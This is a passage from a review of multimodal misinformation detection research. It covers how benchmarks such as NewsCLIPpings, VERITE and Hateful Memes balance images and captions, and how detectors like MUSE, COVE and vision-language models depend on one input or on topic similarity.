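The 75% for Fakeddit therefore doesn't mean that three quarters of its posts require comparing the image with the caption. In some of these posts, the image and caption may provide redundant information. In others, both may be needed only because two pieces of evidence are more convincing than one, which a model can represent by adding a score for the image to a score for the caption. Papadopoulos and colleagues judged that only about 14% of the Fakeddit posts they sampled were misinformation involving both image and text.

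People also find these ratings difficult. *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) reports a separate study in which annotators saw both inputs at once and had to imagine what they would have concluded from only one. For questions about images, one of the three annotators consistently credited the image alone, while the other two credited the combination. Annotators also agreed poorly on whether the humor or sarcasm in a video came from the words alone or from the words and picture together.

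The study also tested a procedure that avoids this problem. Different people label each item from one input, the other, or both, and researchers calculate the decomposition from their answers. On two sets of questions about images, synergy was by far the largest part, as it was in the direct ratings. Fakeddit would need three groups of annotators, who would see only the image, only the caption, or both. A post that all three groups label correctly doesn't require comparing the image with the caption, but a post that only the third group labels correctly may.

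## Test sets built so that neither the image nor the caption is enough

Researchers can use the same caption, or the same image, in both a true pair and a false one, so that one input alone doesn't determine the label. Papadopoulos and colleagues called this "modality balancing" when they introduced VERITE, but other teams had already applied the idea to hateful memes, news photographs and questions about images.

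### Why a balanced caption can't give away the label

Suppose each caption in a test set appears equally often with the label true and the label false. A caption-only detector receives the same input each time a caption appears, so it gives the same answer each time and is right exactly half the time. Its accuracy over the whole test set is therefore exactly 50%. A detector that answers at random also gets 50% on average. This result doesn't depend on how the detector works, so a better language model or more training data can't improve its accuracy. The same holds for image-only detectors if each image also appears equally often with each label.

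True and false pairs must be balanced for each caption, not just across the test set as a whole, so that P(true | caption) = 1/2 for every caption. In the full-stop example, P(true) was 1/2, but every label could be predicted from the caption alone.

When a test set is only partly balanced, the same reasoning gives an upper limit:

best caption-only accuracy = (1/N) × Σ over captions of how often the caption has its most common label.

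Images can still predict the label when only the captions are balanced. If the images are balanced too, a detector that only adds an image score to a caption score can't be perfect, but it can still beat 50% accuracy, as in the four-cell example.

### Questions about images and hateful memes

*Making the V in VQA Matter* (Goyal, Khot and colleagues, 2016) balanced a dataset of questions about photographs. In the original, a model could score 87% on questions beginning "Do you see a" by always answering "yes". The researchers showed workers a question, its photograph and 24 similar photographs, and asked them to pick one of the 24 for which the question made sense but had a different answer. A model that sees only the question gives the same answer for both photographs, so it gets at least one wrong.

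The balancing was incomplete. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable photograph, often because the alternative is rare, such as a banana that isn't yellow. For about 9%, the new photograph had the same answer as the old one.

Balancing the data made the images matter more. A question-only model scored 48.2% on the original data and 41.5% on the balanced data, with about the same amount of training data. The best model that also used the image fell from 60.4% to 56.1%, so its lead grew from 12.2 to 14.6 points.

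In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) made hateful memes harmless by minimally changing either the picture or the text. They call these replacements "benign confounders". One of their illustrations pairs a picture of a skunk with the words "love the way you smell today". Replacing the skunk with roses turns the words into a compliment, and replacing the words with a remark about how skunks smell turns the meme into a statement of fact.

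Their test set is 40% memes that are hateful only when the picture and text are combined, 20% harmless versions of hateful memes with the picture replaced, 20% harmless versions with the text replaced, 10% random harmless memes, and 10% memes that are hateful from the picture or text alone. If each harmless version is made from a different hateful meme in the test set, an ideal text-only model could still reach 80% accuracy. Only the memes with a replaced picture have the same text as a hateful meme, and the model would get one meme wrong in each of those pairs.

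The text-only model scored 62.8%, and the two image-only models scored about 52% and 53%. Averaging the outputs of an image model and a text model gave 63.2%, hardly better than text alone. The best model that processed both inputs jointly reached 69.5%, which suggests that interaction between picture and text helps on this test, though that model also had extra pretraining on image-text pairs. Trained human annotators scored 84.7%.

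### NewsCLIPpings: true captions with the wrong photographs

In *NewsCLIPpings*, Luo, Darrell and Rohrbach (2021) applied balancing to news photographs after finding that the images weren't needed in an earlier dataset, TamperedNews. That dataset was made by replacing names in news articles, and one of its tasks is to choose which of two articles belongs to a photograph. On a subset about outdoor places, a text-only model trained on just the names chose correctly 96% of the time, compared with 76% for the original system, which also used the photograph.

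In NewsCLIPpings, every caption stays as a journalist wrote it and appears once with its own photograph and once with another from the same news collection. Luo and colleagues chose the wrong photographs in four ways:

- the photograph that best matches the caption
- the photograph from a story with a similar caption
- a photograph of the same person in a different context
- a photograph of a similar scene from a different event

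The two stories had to be at least 30 days apart, and their captions could not share any names, except in the same-person subset. A filter then adjusted the selection so that unmodified CLIP, given a caption and the two photographs, would pick the right photograph only half the time. Choosing the photograph that CLIP matches more closely to the caption therefore doesn't solve the test, though trained detectors may still rely on similarity in subtler ways.

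A caption-only detector must score exactly 50% on a test set built this way. The photographs aren't balanced, except in the small same-person subset, so Luo and colleagues checked for image-only bias by running CLIP with its text input set to zero.

| How the wrong photograph was chosen | Image only | Image and caption |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the caption | 54.7% | 67.0% |
| Similar caption | 52.5% | 69.4% |
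| Same person | 50.0% | 61.0% |
| Similar scene | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Equal mix of all four | 52.9% | 60.2% |

The image-only scores are close to chance, but on the mixed set they account for 2.9 of the 10.2 points by which the detector with both inputs beats guessing. Some generic photographs may match many captions and so turn up more often in false pairs than in true ones. The low accuracy of the detector with both inputs is partly due to a lack of training data, since a detector trained on all the subsets together scored 66.1% on the mixed set.

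The test is also hard for people. In a sample of 200 mixed pairs, raters who weren't allowed to search the web were right 65.6% of the time. They recognized 96% of the true pairs but only 35% of the false ones. Five people rated each pair, and all five were wrong on 31 of them. Luo and colleagues estimate that about two thirds of those 31 could be solved with more knowledge of the people and context. The rest may not contain enough information for anyone to solve, which would limit even an excellent detector's score.

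### How the VERITE team built its test set

An algorithm produced all the mismatches in NewsCLIPpings. Papadopoulos and colleagues wanted false claims that people had spread, so they started from Snopes and Reuters fact-checks of miscaptioned images. They left out articles filed under other headings, such as "false claim", "satire" and "scam". They kept an edited or AI-generated picture only if its maker hadn't intended to mislead and the claim misrepresented the picture's origin or content.

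They took the image, the false claim about it and the correct description from each article. If the claim didn't misrepresent something about the image, they dropped the item as asymmetric misinformation.

They then edited the captions to remove shortcuts. They deleted words such as "supposedly" and "allegedly", rewrote each false caption to follow the grammar of the true one, and made both begin with a phrase such as "An image shows". They also checked the spelling and looked for copies of the images without watermarks.

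For the out-of-context pairs, they searched Google Images with keywords from the true caption and chose a picture with a plausible but misleading connection to it. For the Murmansk caption, the keywords were "collapsed railway bridge". The 338 articles yielded 1,000 pairs:

| | True caption | False caption |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 338 true pairs | 338 miscaptioned images |
| Image from the search | 324 out-of-context pairs | none |

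Each original image appears in one true pair and one miscaptioned pair. Each true caption appears in a true pair and, in all but 14 cases, also in an out-of-context pair. But the false captions and the images from the search each appear only once.

### What detectors score on VERITE

The researchers trained the same detectors as in their earlier comparisons, now with three classes. They took the out-of-context training pairs from NewsCLIPpings and tried eight sources of false captions, three of which are shown in the table. A detector that gives every item the same label can score 33.8%.

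| Source of false captions in training | Caption only | Image only | Both, attention version |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-NESt (swapped names) | 33.1% | 33.8% | 47.7% |
| CHASMA-D (Reddit captions) | 40.6% | 37.5% | 49.0% |
| CLIP-NESt and CHASMA-D | 43.7% | 34.8% | 52.1% |

The last row has the highest scores for the caption alone and for both inputs together, and the middle row has the highest score for the image alone. With all eight sources, the attention version beat both single-input detectors. On average, its accuracy was 28% higher than the caption-only detector's and 43% higher than the image-only detector's.

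Papadopoulos and colleagues correctly conclude that VERITE shows no unimodal bias by their criterion, which is whether a single-input detector outperforms one with both inputs. But in the last row, the detector with both inputs beats a constant answer by 18.3 points, and the caption-only detector beats it by 9.9, just over half as much. The false captions must still differ from the true ones in some way that the detector can recognize, despite the careful editing. Some of that difference could be real evidence, such as an implausible claim.

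Overall accuracy also hides large differences between classes. The detector that scored 52.1% correctly classified 70.7% of the true pairs and 52.2% of the out-of-context pairs, but only 33.4% of the miscaptioned images. With CHASMA-D as the only source of false captions, accuracy on miscaptioned images was 13.0%.

### What the balancing leaves open

We can calculate the accuracy of an ideal single-input detector from the published counts. Suppose a caption-only detector recognized all 338 false captions. It couldn't tell whether a true caption had the right image, so it would do best to label every pair with a true caption as true. It would be right on 338 + 338 = 676 of the 1,000 pairs, or 67.6%. An ideal image-only detector would recognize the 324 images from the search and label the rest true, so it would be right on 324 + 338 = 662 pairs, or 66.2%.

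Both limits are far above 52.1%, the score of the best detector with two inputs. A score around that level therefore doesn't prove that a detector needs both inputs, so the single-input baselines are still necessary.

Two perfect classifiers, one for false captions and one for images from the search, could together reach 100% without comparing the image with the caption. Any pair that neither flagged would count as true. This works because the test set never pairs a false caption with an image from the search. Recognizing those images looks difficult in practice, since no image-only detector scored above 37.5%.

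The gap is clearest when researchers use only two of the three classes. VERITE does this in an experiment called VERITE-B, which tests true pairs against miscaptioned images and, separately, against out-of-context pairs. In the test against miscaptioned images, every caption appears once, so captions alone could in principle give 100% accuracy, while images alone can give only 50%. After training on CHASMA-D, the caption-only detector scored 64.8%, the concatenation version 64.5% and the attention version 58.4%, the same pattern as on COSMOS.

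Papadopoulos and colleagues take this as evidence that modality balancing is crucial, and they advise against using VERITE-B. However, the false captions are just as unbalanced in the full test. Adding the out-of-context pairs lowers a caption-only detector's score because the detector can't tell them from true pairs, but it doesn't make the image more useful for recognizing miscaptioned pairs.

In the test against out-of-context pairs, a caption-only detector can score at most 338 out of 662, or 51.1%. Four of the five caption-only detectors scored between 50.0% and 50.6%, as expected. The fifth scored 46.5%, which shouldn't be possible. A caption-only detector must get at least one of the two pairs containing each repeated caption right, so its minimum score is 324 out of 662, or 48.9%. Either some of the repeated captions aren't exact copies or the published number is wrong.

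### Later scores on the same tests

Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Multimodal Reconstruction for Misinformation Detection*, raised the scores with new training data and a new detector, LAMAR. To make the training data, they gave news photographs and their captions to LLaVA, a vision-language model, and had it write false versions of the captions. LAMAR takes an image and a caption and is designed to reconstruct the CLIP vector of the truthful caption. A large difference between the reconstruction and the caption it received is meant to suggest that someone altered the caption.

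The table compares the best scores from the two papers with the limits calculated above. None of these detectors used web search or other outside evidence.

| Test | Caption-only limit | Image-only limit | Best caption-only score | Best score with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three classes | 67.6% | 66.2% | 43.7% | 54.2% |
| True or miscaptioned | 100% | 50.0% | 64.8% | 66.0% |
| True or out of context | 51.1% | 100% | 50.6% | 76.3% |

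The last row, where LAMAR scored 84.7%, is the best evidence that detectors use both inputs. The captions alone can contribute almost nothing to that score, and LAMAR learned the task from NewsCLIPpings, where the images alone predict the label only weakly.

For miscaptioned images, LAMAR is only 1.2 points ahead of the caption-only detector from 2023. With 676 pairs, the standard error of each score is about 1.8 points, so the gap is no real evidence that using the image helps. The two detectors were also trained on different data, and the results for LAMAR don't include a caption-only baseline.

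The experiments with LLaVA's captions also show why a separate test set matters. LLaVA's false captions sometimes rambled, so the researchers tried removing those much longer than the originals. Without this filter, detectors did best on held-out captions from the same source, at 79% to 83.4% accuracy. On VERITE, they did best when captions more than 10 characters longer than the original were removed. The longer captions were probably easier to recognize as machine-written, which would not have helped with claims written by people.

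### Why miscaptioned images can't be fully balanced

To balance a false caption, a test set would need an image for which that caption is true. Such images exist for some false captions. For example, a caption that wrongly places a collapsed bridge in wartime Ukraine could be paired with a photograph of a bridge that did collapse there. But many false captions describe events that never happened, so no genuine photograph could match them.

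If every caption in a test set must also appear in a true pair, then every caption truthfully describes some image, and all the false pairs are out of context in the narrow sense that a truthful caption is attached to the wrong image. A fully balanced test can therefore cover only that kind of misinformation. VERITE and NepOOC-M also include miscaptioned images, but they leave those images' captions unbalanced.

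Careful editing, as in VERITE, can reduce unimodal bias, but unlike balancing, it doesn't guarantee that the bias is gone. A stronger language model might find a difference between true and false captions that the editors and the 2023 detectors missed.

### Whether to leave out items that one input settles

VERITE excludes asymmetric misinformation, which is harder to justify if the aim is to predict how a detector will perform on social media, where such items are common. If a doctored photograph is enough to show that a post is false, a detector should use that evidence.

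Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this view in *Harmful Visual Content Manipulation Matters in Misinformation Detection Under Multimedia Scenarios*. They ran image-manipulation detection software on the Twitter dataset and found manipulated pictures in about 66.4% of the fake posts and 10.0% of the real ones. They then gave five existing fake-news detectors additional features for whether a picture had been manipulated and whether the manipulation was harmful. Accuracy rose by 0.3 to 1.6 points on GossipCop, Weibo and Twitter.

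Those gains are surprisingly small. Given the published counts of 7,898 fake and 6,026 real posts, labeling every post with a manipulated picture as fake and the rest as real would be right about 77% of the time. The five detectors scored at most 67.8% on Twitter even with the new features. Either the percentages don't reflect the posts used for testing, or the detectors make poor use of a strong cue.

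The "harmful" feature also needs cautious interpretation, because nobody labeled the intentions behind the edits. Wang and colleagues trained it by assuming that any manipulation in a real post was harmless, so it may partly reflect what edited pictures in real posts look like rather than intent.

A detector trained on items whose label can be predicted from the image or the caption alone may fail when that input changes. Lin and colleagues warn that models trained on biased benchmarks are vulnerable to attacks on the input they depend on.

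*Fact or Fake?* (Sagar, Bennamoun and colleagues, 2026) tested five deepfake detectors, which look for traces of editing or AI generation in the image alone, on MMFakeBench and on DGM4, a dataset that includes altered faces and text. The detectors' F1 scores ranged from 25% to 53% on MMFakeBench and from 33% to 49% on DGM4.

They also built a fact-checking system in which one language model searches for evidence about the text and the image, two others debate the findings, and a fourth gives the verdict. Its F1 was 81% on MMFakeBench and 55% on DGM4. When they added a deepfake detector's verdict to the evidence, F1 fell to 74% and 51%. They say this happened because most false items in MMFakeBench don't involve visible manipulation, so the detector often classifies the image as real, which makes the false claim look more credible.

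The deepfake detectors' own scores on MMFakeBench are hard to interpret. One detector has 79% accuracy and 53% recall, and the recall appears to be an average over the two classes. If about 69% of the items are false, as in the portion Lin and colleagues used for validation, a detector with that recall could be at most about 71% accurate. The researchers may have used a different mix of items or scored the detectors against different labels.

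The drop in the fact-checking system's score is more informative, but it shows a problem with how the system used the detector. Finding an edited face may be good evidence against a post, but finding no edits is little evidence that the caption is true. A system that ignored "real" verdicts might avoid most of the drop. The results support testing image-caption comparison separately, but they don't show that evidence from one input is useless.

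To handle asymmetric items in practice, Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest first identifying each post's type, then sending false claims and manipulated images to single-input detectors and the rest to a multimodal one. They haven't tested this, and the sorting step could be difficult, since Lin and colleagues' automatic labels missed most of the image-biased items in their MMFakeBench sample.

Running every detector on every post would avoid the sorting, but false alarms would add up. If three detectors each independently flagged 5% of honest posts, together they would flag about 14%.

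A test of whether detectors compare image and caption should leave out one-sided items, but a benchmark could still include them as a separate category with its own score. Kiela and colleagues reserved 10% of their test set for memes whose image or text is hateful on its own, and the VERITE team could do something similar with the fact-checks it set aside as "false claims".

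## Whether detectors that need both inputs check facts or only similarity

A detector that scores 90% on NewsCLIPpings must relate the photograph to the caption, since neither alone predicts the label well. It might check whether the photograph comes from the event in the caption, or it might only measure whether the two have similar subjects.

In *Similarity over Factuality*, Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2024) built a detector that can only measure similarity, and it performed as well as far more complex systems.

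### A detector that uses six numbers

The researchers named the detector MUSE, for "multimodal similarities". It uses the photograph and caption along with one text and one image from the web. A reverse image search on the photograph returns text from pages where it appears, and a search on the caption returns images. The researchers keep the text most similar to the caption and the image most similar to the photograph.

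CLIP turns each of these four items into a vector. The similarity of two vectors a and b is the cosine of the angle between them:

s(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|).

Four items form six pairs, so the classifier receives only six numbers, not the names, dates or pixels. The researchers trained several ordinary classifiers on NewsCLIPpings, including a small neural network and a random forest, which is a set of decision trees that vote. The table shows the neural network's accuracy with different similarities.

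| Similarities used | NewsCLIPpings | VERITE, true or out of context |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph and caption | 80.7% | 70.9% |
| Photograph and retrieved image | 79.9% | 68.0% |
| Caption and retrieved text | 71.8% | 52.2% |
| Retrieved image and retrieved text | 68.7% | 56.1% |
| Caption and retrieved image | 55.5% | 55.8% |
| Photograph and retrieved text | 54.0% | 50.7% |
| All except photograph and caption | 85.6% | 69.7% |
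| All six | 90.0% | 80.5% |

The first row is surprising because Luo and colleagues adjusted NewsCLIPpings so that CLIP would pick the right photograph only half the time. A likely reason is that MUSE uses a larger version of CLIP, which came out after the dataset. With a smaller version, all six similarities together give 85.4%.

On NewsCLIPpings, MUSE scored about the same as the best earlier system, RED-DOT (90.3%), a Transformer that also judges which evidence is relevant. It beat SNIFFER (88.4%), a vision-language model fine-tuned for this task. In a separate comparison on VERITE's true and out-of-context pairs, MUSE scored 80.6% and RED-DOT 76.9%, but MUSE's lead is uncertain because both scores varied by four or five points between parts of the test set.

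The random forest stayed accurate when the researchers trained it on only 1% of the data, or 710 pairs, and it kept some of its accuracy with just 36. That may be enough examples to find a rough cutoff for one or two similarity scores, but it is too few to learn much about world events.

Papadopoulos and colleagues also built a larger detector called AITR, a Transformer that receives both the full CLIP vectors and the six similarities. It scored 93.3% on NewsCLIPpings and 81.0% on VERITE's true and out-of-context pairs. Without the similarities, it scored 89.4% and 71.0%. The vectors contain everything needed to calculate the similarities, so the ten-point drop on VERITE suggests that the Transformer had not learned an equally reliable comparison by itself.

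### Why a web search separates true pairs from mismatched ones

The true pairs in NewsCLIPpings come from the BBC, the *Guardian*, *USA Today* and the *Washington Post*. Search engines index these sites well, so a search for a true pair often returns the original article or a closely related one. The retrieved image then looks like the photograph, and the retrieved text reads like the caption.

For a mismatched pair, searching with the photograph returns text about the photograph's own event, and searching with the caption returns images of a different event. Both similarities drop. The table gives the median values that Papadopoulos and colleagues found. (CLIP similarity between an image and a text is usually low, so 0.3 is a good match.)

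| Test set and label | Photograph and caption | Photograph and retrieved image | Caption and retrieved text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsCLIPpings, true | 0.27 | 0.91 | 0.63 |
| NewsCLIPpings, out of context | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.32 |
| VERITE, true | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.32 |
| VERITE, out of context | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| VERITE, miscaptioned | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.46 |

In *COVE*, Tonglet, Thiem and Gurevych (2025) tested how much of NewsCLIPpings they could classify by matching search results alone. They called a caption accurate if a page with the same photograph had exactly the same caption, or if searching for the caption returned nearly the same photograph. They called it out of context if exactly the same caption appeared online with a clearly different picture. In a validation sample of 1,500 pairs, these rules caught 35.5% of the out-of-context pairs.

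Finding a caption's original photograph is evidence that someone has moved the caption. But this works only if the original is online and easy to find, which is much less likely when someone takes a photograph on a phone and posts it with a false story an hour later.

### What happens when only the date is wrong

Suppose someone takes VERITE's true caption about the collapsed railway bridge in Murmansk and changes the year from 2020 to 2023. We can follow the three most useful similarities:

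- **Photograph and caption:** Both still concern a collapsed railway bridge, and the photograph doesn't show the year, so their similarity barely changes.
- **Photograph and retrieved image:** A search for the altered caption would probably still return pictures of the same bridge.
- **Caption and retrieved text:** The photograph is the same, so the reverse image search returns the same article as before, and nearly all of its description still fits the caption.

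The classifier receives almost the same numbers and gives the same answer, "true". Even if the retrieved article states the correct year, MUSE can't use it, because the year affects the result only through a small change in the similarity score. Replacing Murmansk with another city might lower the scores a little more, but most of the caption would still match.

VERITE's miscaptioned images produce this failure on a larger scale. MUSE and AITR correctly classified about 90% and 92% of the true pairs and about 70% of the out-of-context pairs, but only 12.4% and 13.0% of the miscaptioned pairs. In a test with equal numbers of true and miscaptioned pairs, their accuracies were 51.2% and 51.8%, hardly better than guessing. MUSE flagged miscaptioned pairs as false only slightly more often than true ones (12.4% compared with 10.1%).

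Neither detector was trained on false captions, so the test doesn't show what they could learn from better data. But the medians suggest that more training would not be enough for MUSE. True and miscaptioned pairs have almost the same values in the first two columns. In the last column, the miscaptioned pairs score higher, which is the opposite of the pattern a detector learns from NewsCLIPpings.

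One possible explanation is that false claims spread widely enough for the search to find copies of them. The search may also return the fact-check that quotes the claim. A classifier trained on such data might learn another shortcut, which is to call a caption false because it resembles text on the web.

In their 2025 paper on LAMAR, Papadopoulos and colleagues left out web evidence partly because of this risk of leaked fact-checks. When they trained AITR on false captions written by LLaVA, it scored 62.9% on true and miscaptioned pairs. This clearly improves on 51.8% but is still below the best caption-only score, so the gain may come from the wording of the captions.

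### What needing both inputs does and doesn't establish

The results support the following argument:

1. If neither input alone predicts the label, a high score shows that the detector responds to how images and captions are paired.
2. A measure of whether the image and caption share a topic can be enough to produce a high score.
3. A caption with the wrong date or place can match the topic of a photograph as well as the true caption does.
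4. A high score therefore doesn't show that the detector can distinguish a true caption from a false one on the same topic.

MUSE reaches 80.7% with a single similarity score, which shows that a detector can do well just by matching topics. Cosine similarity isn't a sum of separate scores for each input, so Hessel and Lee's EMAP test should show a strong interaction between MUSE's inputs, even though MUSE can't compare a date in the caption with a date in the evidence.

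The scores of RED-DOT and SNIFFER on NewsCLIPpings are therefore weak evidence that they check facts. A detector with a similar score to MUSE doesn't necessarily work the same way, though. Two systems can reach 90% by different methods, and RED-DOT and SNIFFER may use more detailed information.

Checking whether the image and caption match is arguably part of a detector's job, because an out-of-context pair misleads by combining a photograph and a caption that don't belong together. *Mitigating GenAI-powered Evidence Pollution for Out-of-Context Misinformation Detection* (Yan, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from NewsCLIPpings in which a photograph of the former tennis player Tim Henman has a caption about the politician Nick Clegg campaigning in Oldham. The mismatch is a good reason for a detector to reject this pair.

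I think this reply is right about clear mismatches, but it doesn't show that a good match between image and caption is evidence of truth. The VERITE team paired the Murmansk caption with an image of a Chilean bridge, which fits the caption's topic but is the wrong bridge. Both MUSE and AITR missed about 30% of VERITE's out-of-context pairs, which the team chose to look plausible.

### Checking people, places and dates

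Borenstein and colleagues distinguish between posts that give the wrong identity, time, place or event for an image. Comparing the similarity of image and caption might expose a post about a riot that uses a picture of a music festival. A wrong date is harder to detect, since most photographs contain little that would contradict it.

Comparing parts of the image with individual words can reveal smaller mismatches. *UNMATCH* (Li, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that finds the best-matching image region for each word and the best-matching word for each region. A single unsupported detail can then produce a low score even if the image and caption match well overall. On 838 fact-checked pairs from Snopes, the detector had a macro-F1 of 69.8%, compared with 67.2% for an adapted version of an earlier system.

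When the researchers paired images with different claims, the detector rated the pairs as more likely to be false, which confirms that it responds to the pairing. But this doesn't solve the problem of dates, because usually no part of a photograph corresponds to "2018".

Another approach is to ask a vision-language model about each name separately, such as whether London Bridge appears in the image. In *Verifying Cross-modal Entity Consistency in News using Vision-language Models*, Tahmasebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) found that adding reference pictures from the web helped with people and events. But in one of their English datasets, the photographs showed only 293 of the 5,860 people, places and events named in the accompanying articles. The share is probably higher for captions, but many details will still need outside evidence.

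Tonglet and colleagues' system, COVE, first uses web pages, Wikipedia and language models to predict the photograph's source, date, location, event, motivation, and the people and things it shows. A language model, Llama 3, then compares the caption with this description.

The test dataset, 5Pils-OOC, has 624 images, many from India and Ethiopia. Each image has a false caption that fact-checkers debunked and a true one that GPT-4 wrote from the image's known context.

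| Detector | Accuracy, NewsCLIPpings | Accuracy, 5Pils-OOC | False captions caught, 5Pils-OOC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RED-DOT | 90.3% | 46.8% | 50.8% |
| AITR | 93.5% | 52.6% | 23.9% |
| SNIFFER | 88.4% | 56.3% | 26.1% |
| COVE | 86.7% | 58.2% | 83.3% |
| COVE, given the true context | 95.1% | 95.9% | 92.1% |

AITR does best on NewsCLIPpings without the true context, but it is close to guessing on 5Pils-OOC. Tonglet and colleagues report that AITR and RED-DOT labeled every item that had web text as out of context. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the two detectors, because they were trained on news captions but tested with page titles, some in Amharic, Arabic, Hindi or Telugu. Still, a system that verified claims should not treat the mere presence of web text as a sign of falsehood.

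COVE catches most of the false captions but recognizes only 33.0% of the true ones. When the same language model is given the correct context, it is right 95.9% of the time. The true captions are easy for it because GPT-4 wrote them from that context, but it also catches 92.1% of the false captions, which people had spread. Finding the context therefore seems to be much harder than comparing it with the caption.

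Dates are especially difficult to predict. COVE scored 41.5 on NewsCLIPpings and 7.0 on 5Pils-OOC, on a scale where 100 is perfect and the score falls as the predicted year gets further from the correct one. *NewsRECON* (2026) retrieves news articles to work out when and where a photograph originated.

A small experiment by Tonglet and colleagues illustrates why the context is useful. Six students judged new captions for 30 photographs. Accuracy rose from 34.4% to 85.6% for the three who received COVE's description of the context, and from 38.9% to 60.0% for the three who received SNIFFER's explanation of why an earlier caption was wrong. Such an explanation may not cover what the new caption claims. For example, learning that a photograph doesn't show Nick Clegg is little help in judging a caption about its date.

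### Relevant evidence and sufficient evidence

More capable models can also mistake a related source for one that settles the question. In *CMIE* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o scored 83% on NewsCLIPpings without web evidence and only 85% when given the titles of web pages containing the photograph. In the paper's examples, GPT-4o tended to check whether the titles were related to the photograph and caption, rather than whether they supported the connection between the two.

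CMIE prompts the model to explain why the image and caption might belong together, then rates each piece of evidence by its relevance to that explanation. Accuracy rose to 91%. The gain may reflect better reasoning, but MUSE gets 90% on the same test from six similarity scores, although it was trained on the dataset. Miscaptioned images would be a better test of CMIE.

Yan and colleagues tested detectors after mixing misleading material that resembles the claim into real web search results. They had GPT-4 write texts about the caption's subject, or texts supporting or refuting the caption, and used an image generator to make variations of the photograph. On NewsCLIPpings, SNIFFER's accuracy fell from 88.9% to 76.4%, and GPT-4o's from 87.3% to 77.7%.

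The results only partly fit the idea that detectors simply treat similarity as truth, which would lead them to accept more false pairs. For CCN, an older detector, F1 fell much more on false pairs than on true ones, but for GPT-4o it fell more on true pairs. Some of GPT-4's texts contained arguments against the captions, which may have led GPT-4o to reject true pairs.

SNIFFER returned to 87.7% when text evidence was chosen by its similarity to the photograph, instead of to the caption, and image evidence by its similarity to the caption. GPT-4 had written the misleading texts from the captions, so they resembled the captions especially closely. This defense still depends on similarity, so someone could probably weaken it by writing false evidence to match the photograph.

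*SAFE-MR* (Ni, 2026) treats whether a claim is true and whether the evidence is sufficient to decide as separate questions. The paper's example is an aerial photograph of a flood with the caption "This photo shows the 2025 flood in City A." A report of flooding in City A is relevant, but it doesn't show that the photograph was taken there. A record identifying the same image as one of Mabi, Japan, in July 2018 refutes the caption.

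SAFE-MR breaks a post into individual claims and estimates whether each piece of evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is irrelevant. It scores truth and the sufficiency of the evidence separately, and gives no answer if the evidence is too weak or its prediction is too uncertain. During training, Ni removes decisive evidence and penalizes the model if its sufficiency score doesn't fall enough. On a test with incomplete and misleading evidence, when the system left 20% of cases unanswered, its error rate on the rest was 8.5%, compared with 13.8% when the unanswered cases were chosen for having the least confident predictions.

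When SAFE-MR has to label every pair in VERITE, its macro-F1 is 75.8%, with miscaptioned and out-of-context pairs combined into one false class. MUSE's published results imply about 58% on the same task. To reach its score, SAFE-MR would have to detect at least 29% of the miscaptioned images, even if it classified every other pair correctly. That is more than twice the share that MUSE detects.

A simpler classifier that uses the same CLIP encoder and evidence, but doesn't check claims separately or estimate sufficiency, scores 70.9%, so most of that improvement doesn't come from those two steps. Better evidence or different training data may explain much of the simpler classifier's lead over MUSE.

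## Whether large vision-language models lean on one input

Many recent systems skip the training that gave earlier detectors their shortcuts. Instead, they prompt a large vision-language model with the image and caption and ask whether the post is misleading. Because the model hasn't trained on the dataset's labels, it can't have learned from them to use a shortcut such as the punctuation in Khatiwada's captions.

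Removing punctuation from a test set doesn't stop a large vision-language model from relying on one input. The caption may be implausible whatever the photograph shows. The model may remember the event, or an article debunking the claim, from web pages in its training data. When the caption and photograph conflict, the model may rely on the caption.

Plausibility and memorized facts can be good evidence. A model that has memorized the 2015 date of the Glastonbury litter photograph is right to reject the claim about Greta Thunberg. But memorized facts don't help with a photograph taken after the model was trained, so a high score on old posts may be a poor guide to accuracy on new ones.

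### Tests with one input removed

Nobody appears to have published caption-only and image-only scores for prompted models on MMFakeBench, VERITE or NewsCLIPpings, or for the newest models on any misinformation dataset.

Results on NewsCLIPpings give a partial answer, because captions alone can't beat 50% on that dataset and photographs alone do only slightly better. Xiao, Han and colleagues report in *XFACTA* (2025) that GPT-4o scored 80.7% on a sample of its pairs without web evidence. GPT-4o must therefore have related many captions to their photographs, unless it remembered which photograph originally went with each caption.

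*M2-Verify* (2026), a benchmark for checking whether scientific claims agree with images, comes closest to a full single-input test. On its medical claims, GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 of 73.0% with both inputs, 56.4% without the images and 50.9% without the text. On its general science claims, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell from 68.1% to 52.2% without the images. The fine-tuned detector MOCHEG did better on the general science claims with text alone (55.3%) than with both inputs (52.1%), much like the trained detectors on COSMOS.

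Results for news are less clear. *VLDBench Evaluating Multimodal Disinformation with Regulatory Alignment* (2025) compares vision-language models with text-only models. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision scored 74.8% and the text-only Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 70.3%, but the first model is about eleven times larger, so the images may not explain the gap. Qwen2-VL-7B scored 67.3%, slightly below its text-only counterpart at 69.9%. Testing the same model with and without the image would be a fairer comparison.

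*Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) comes closer to that, although its images are evidence about a written claim, not part of a post. GPT-4o classified 64.2% of the claims correctly when given text evidence from fact-checkers. Adding an image that the fact-checkers had used lowered its accuracy to 63.5%, and lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 62.7% to 62.0%. On a separate set of claims, adding the image corrected GPT-4o's verdict 51 times and made a correct verdict wrong 61 times. Annotators judged 80 of those 112 images unnecessary because they repeated the text or were irrelevant, such as a plain portrait.

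How well a model can answer without the image depends heavily on the questions. *MLLMs are Deeply Affected by Modality Bias* (2025) reports that Qwen2.5-VL gave the same answer with and without the image on 56.5% of a set of difficult exam questions. The basic questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) give a model little to guess from, and open models answered 40% to 69% of them correctly with the image but only 5% to 9% without it.

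Even in an image-only test, a model may rely on words inside the image, because many misleading posts are screenshots. *Exploring Vision Language Models for Multimodal and Multilingual Stance Detection* (2025) tested whether models could identify the position a post takes on an issue. For most models, images added little to the text, and what they added came mainly from words inside the images.

### XFacta and memory of the news

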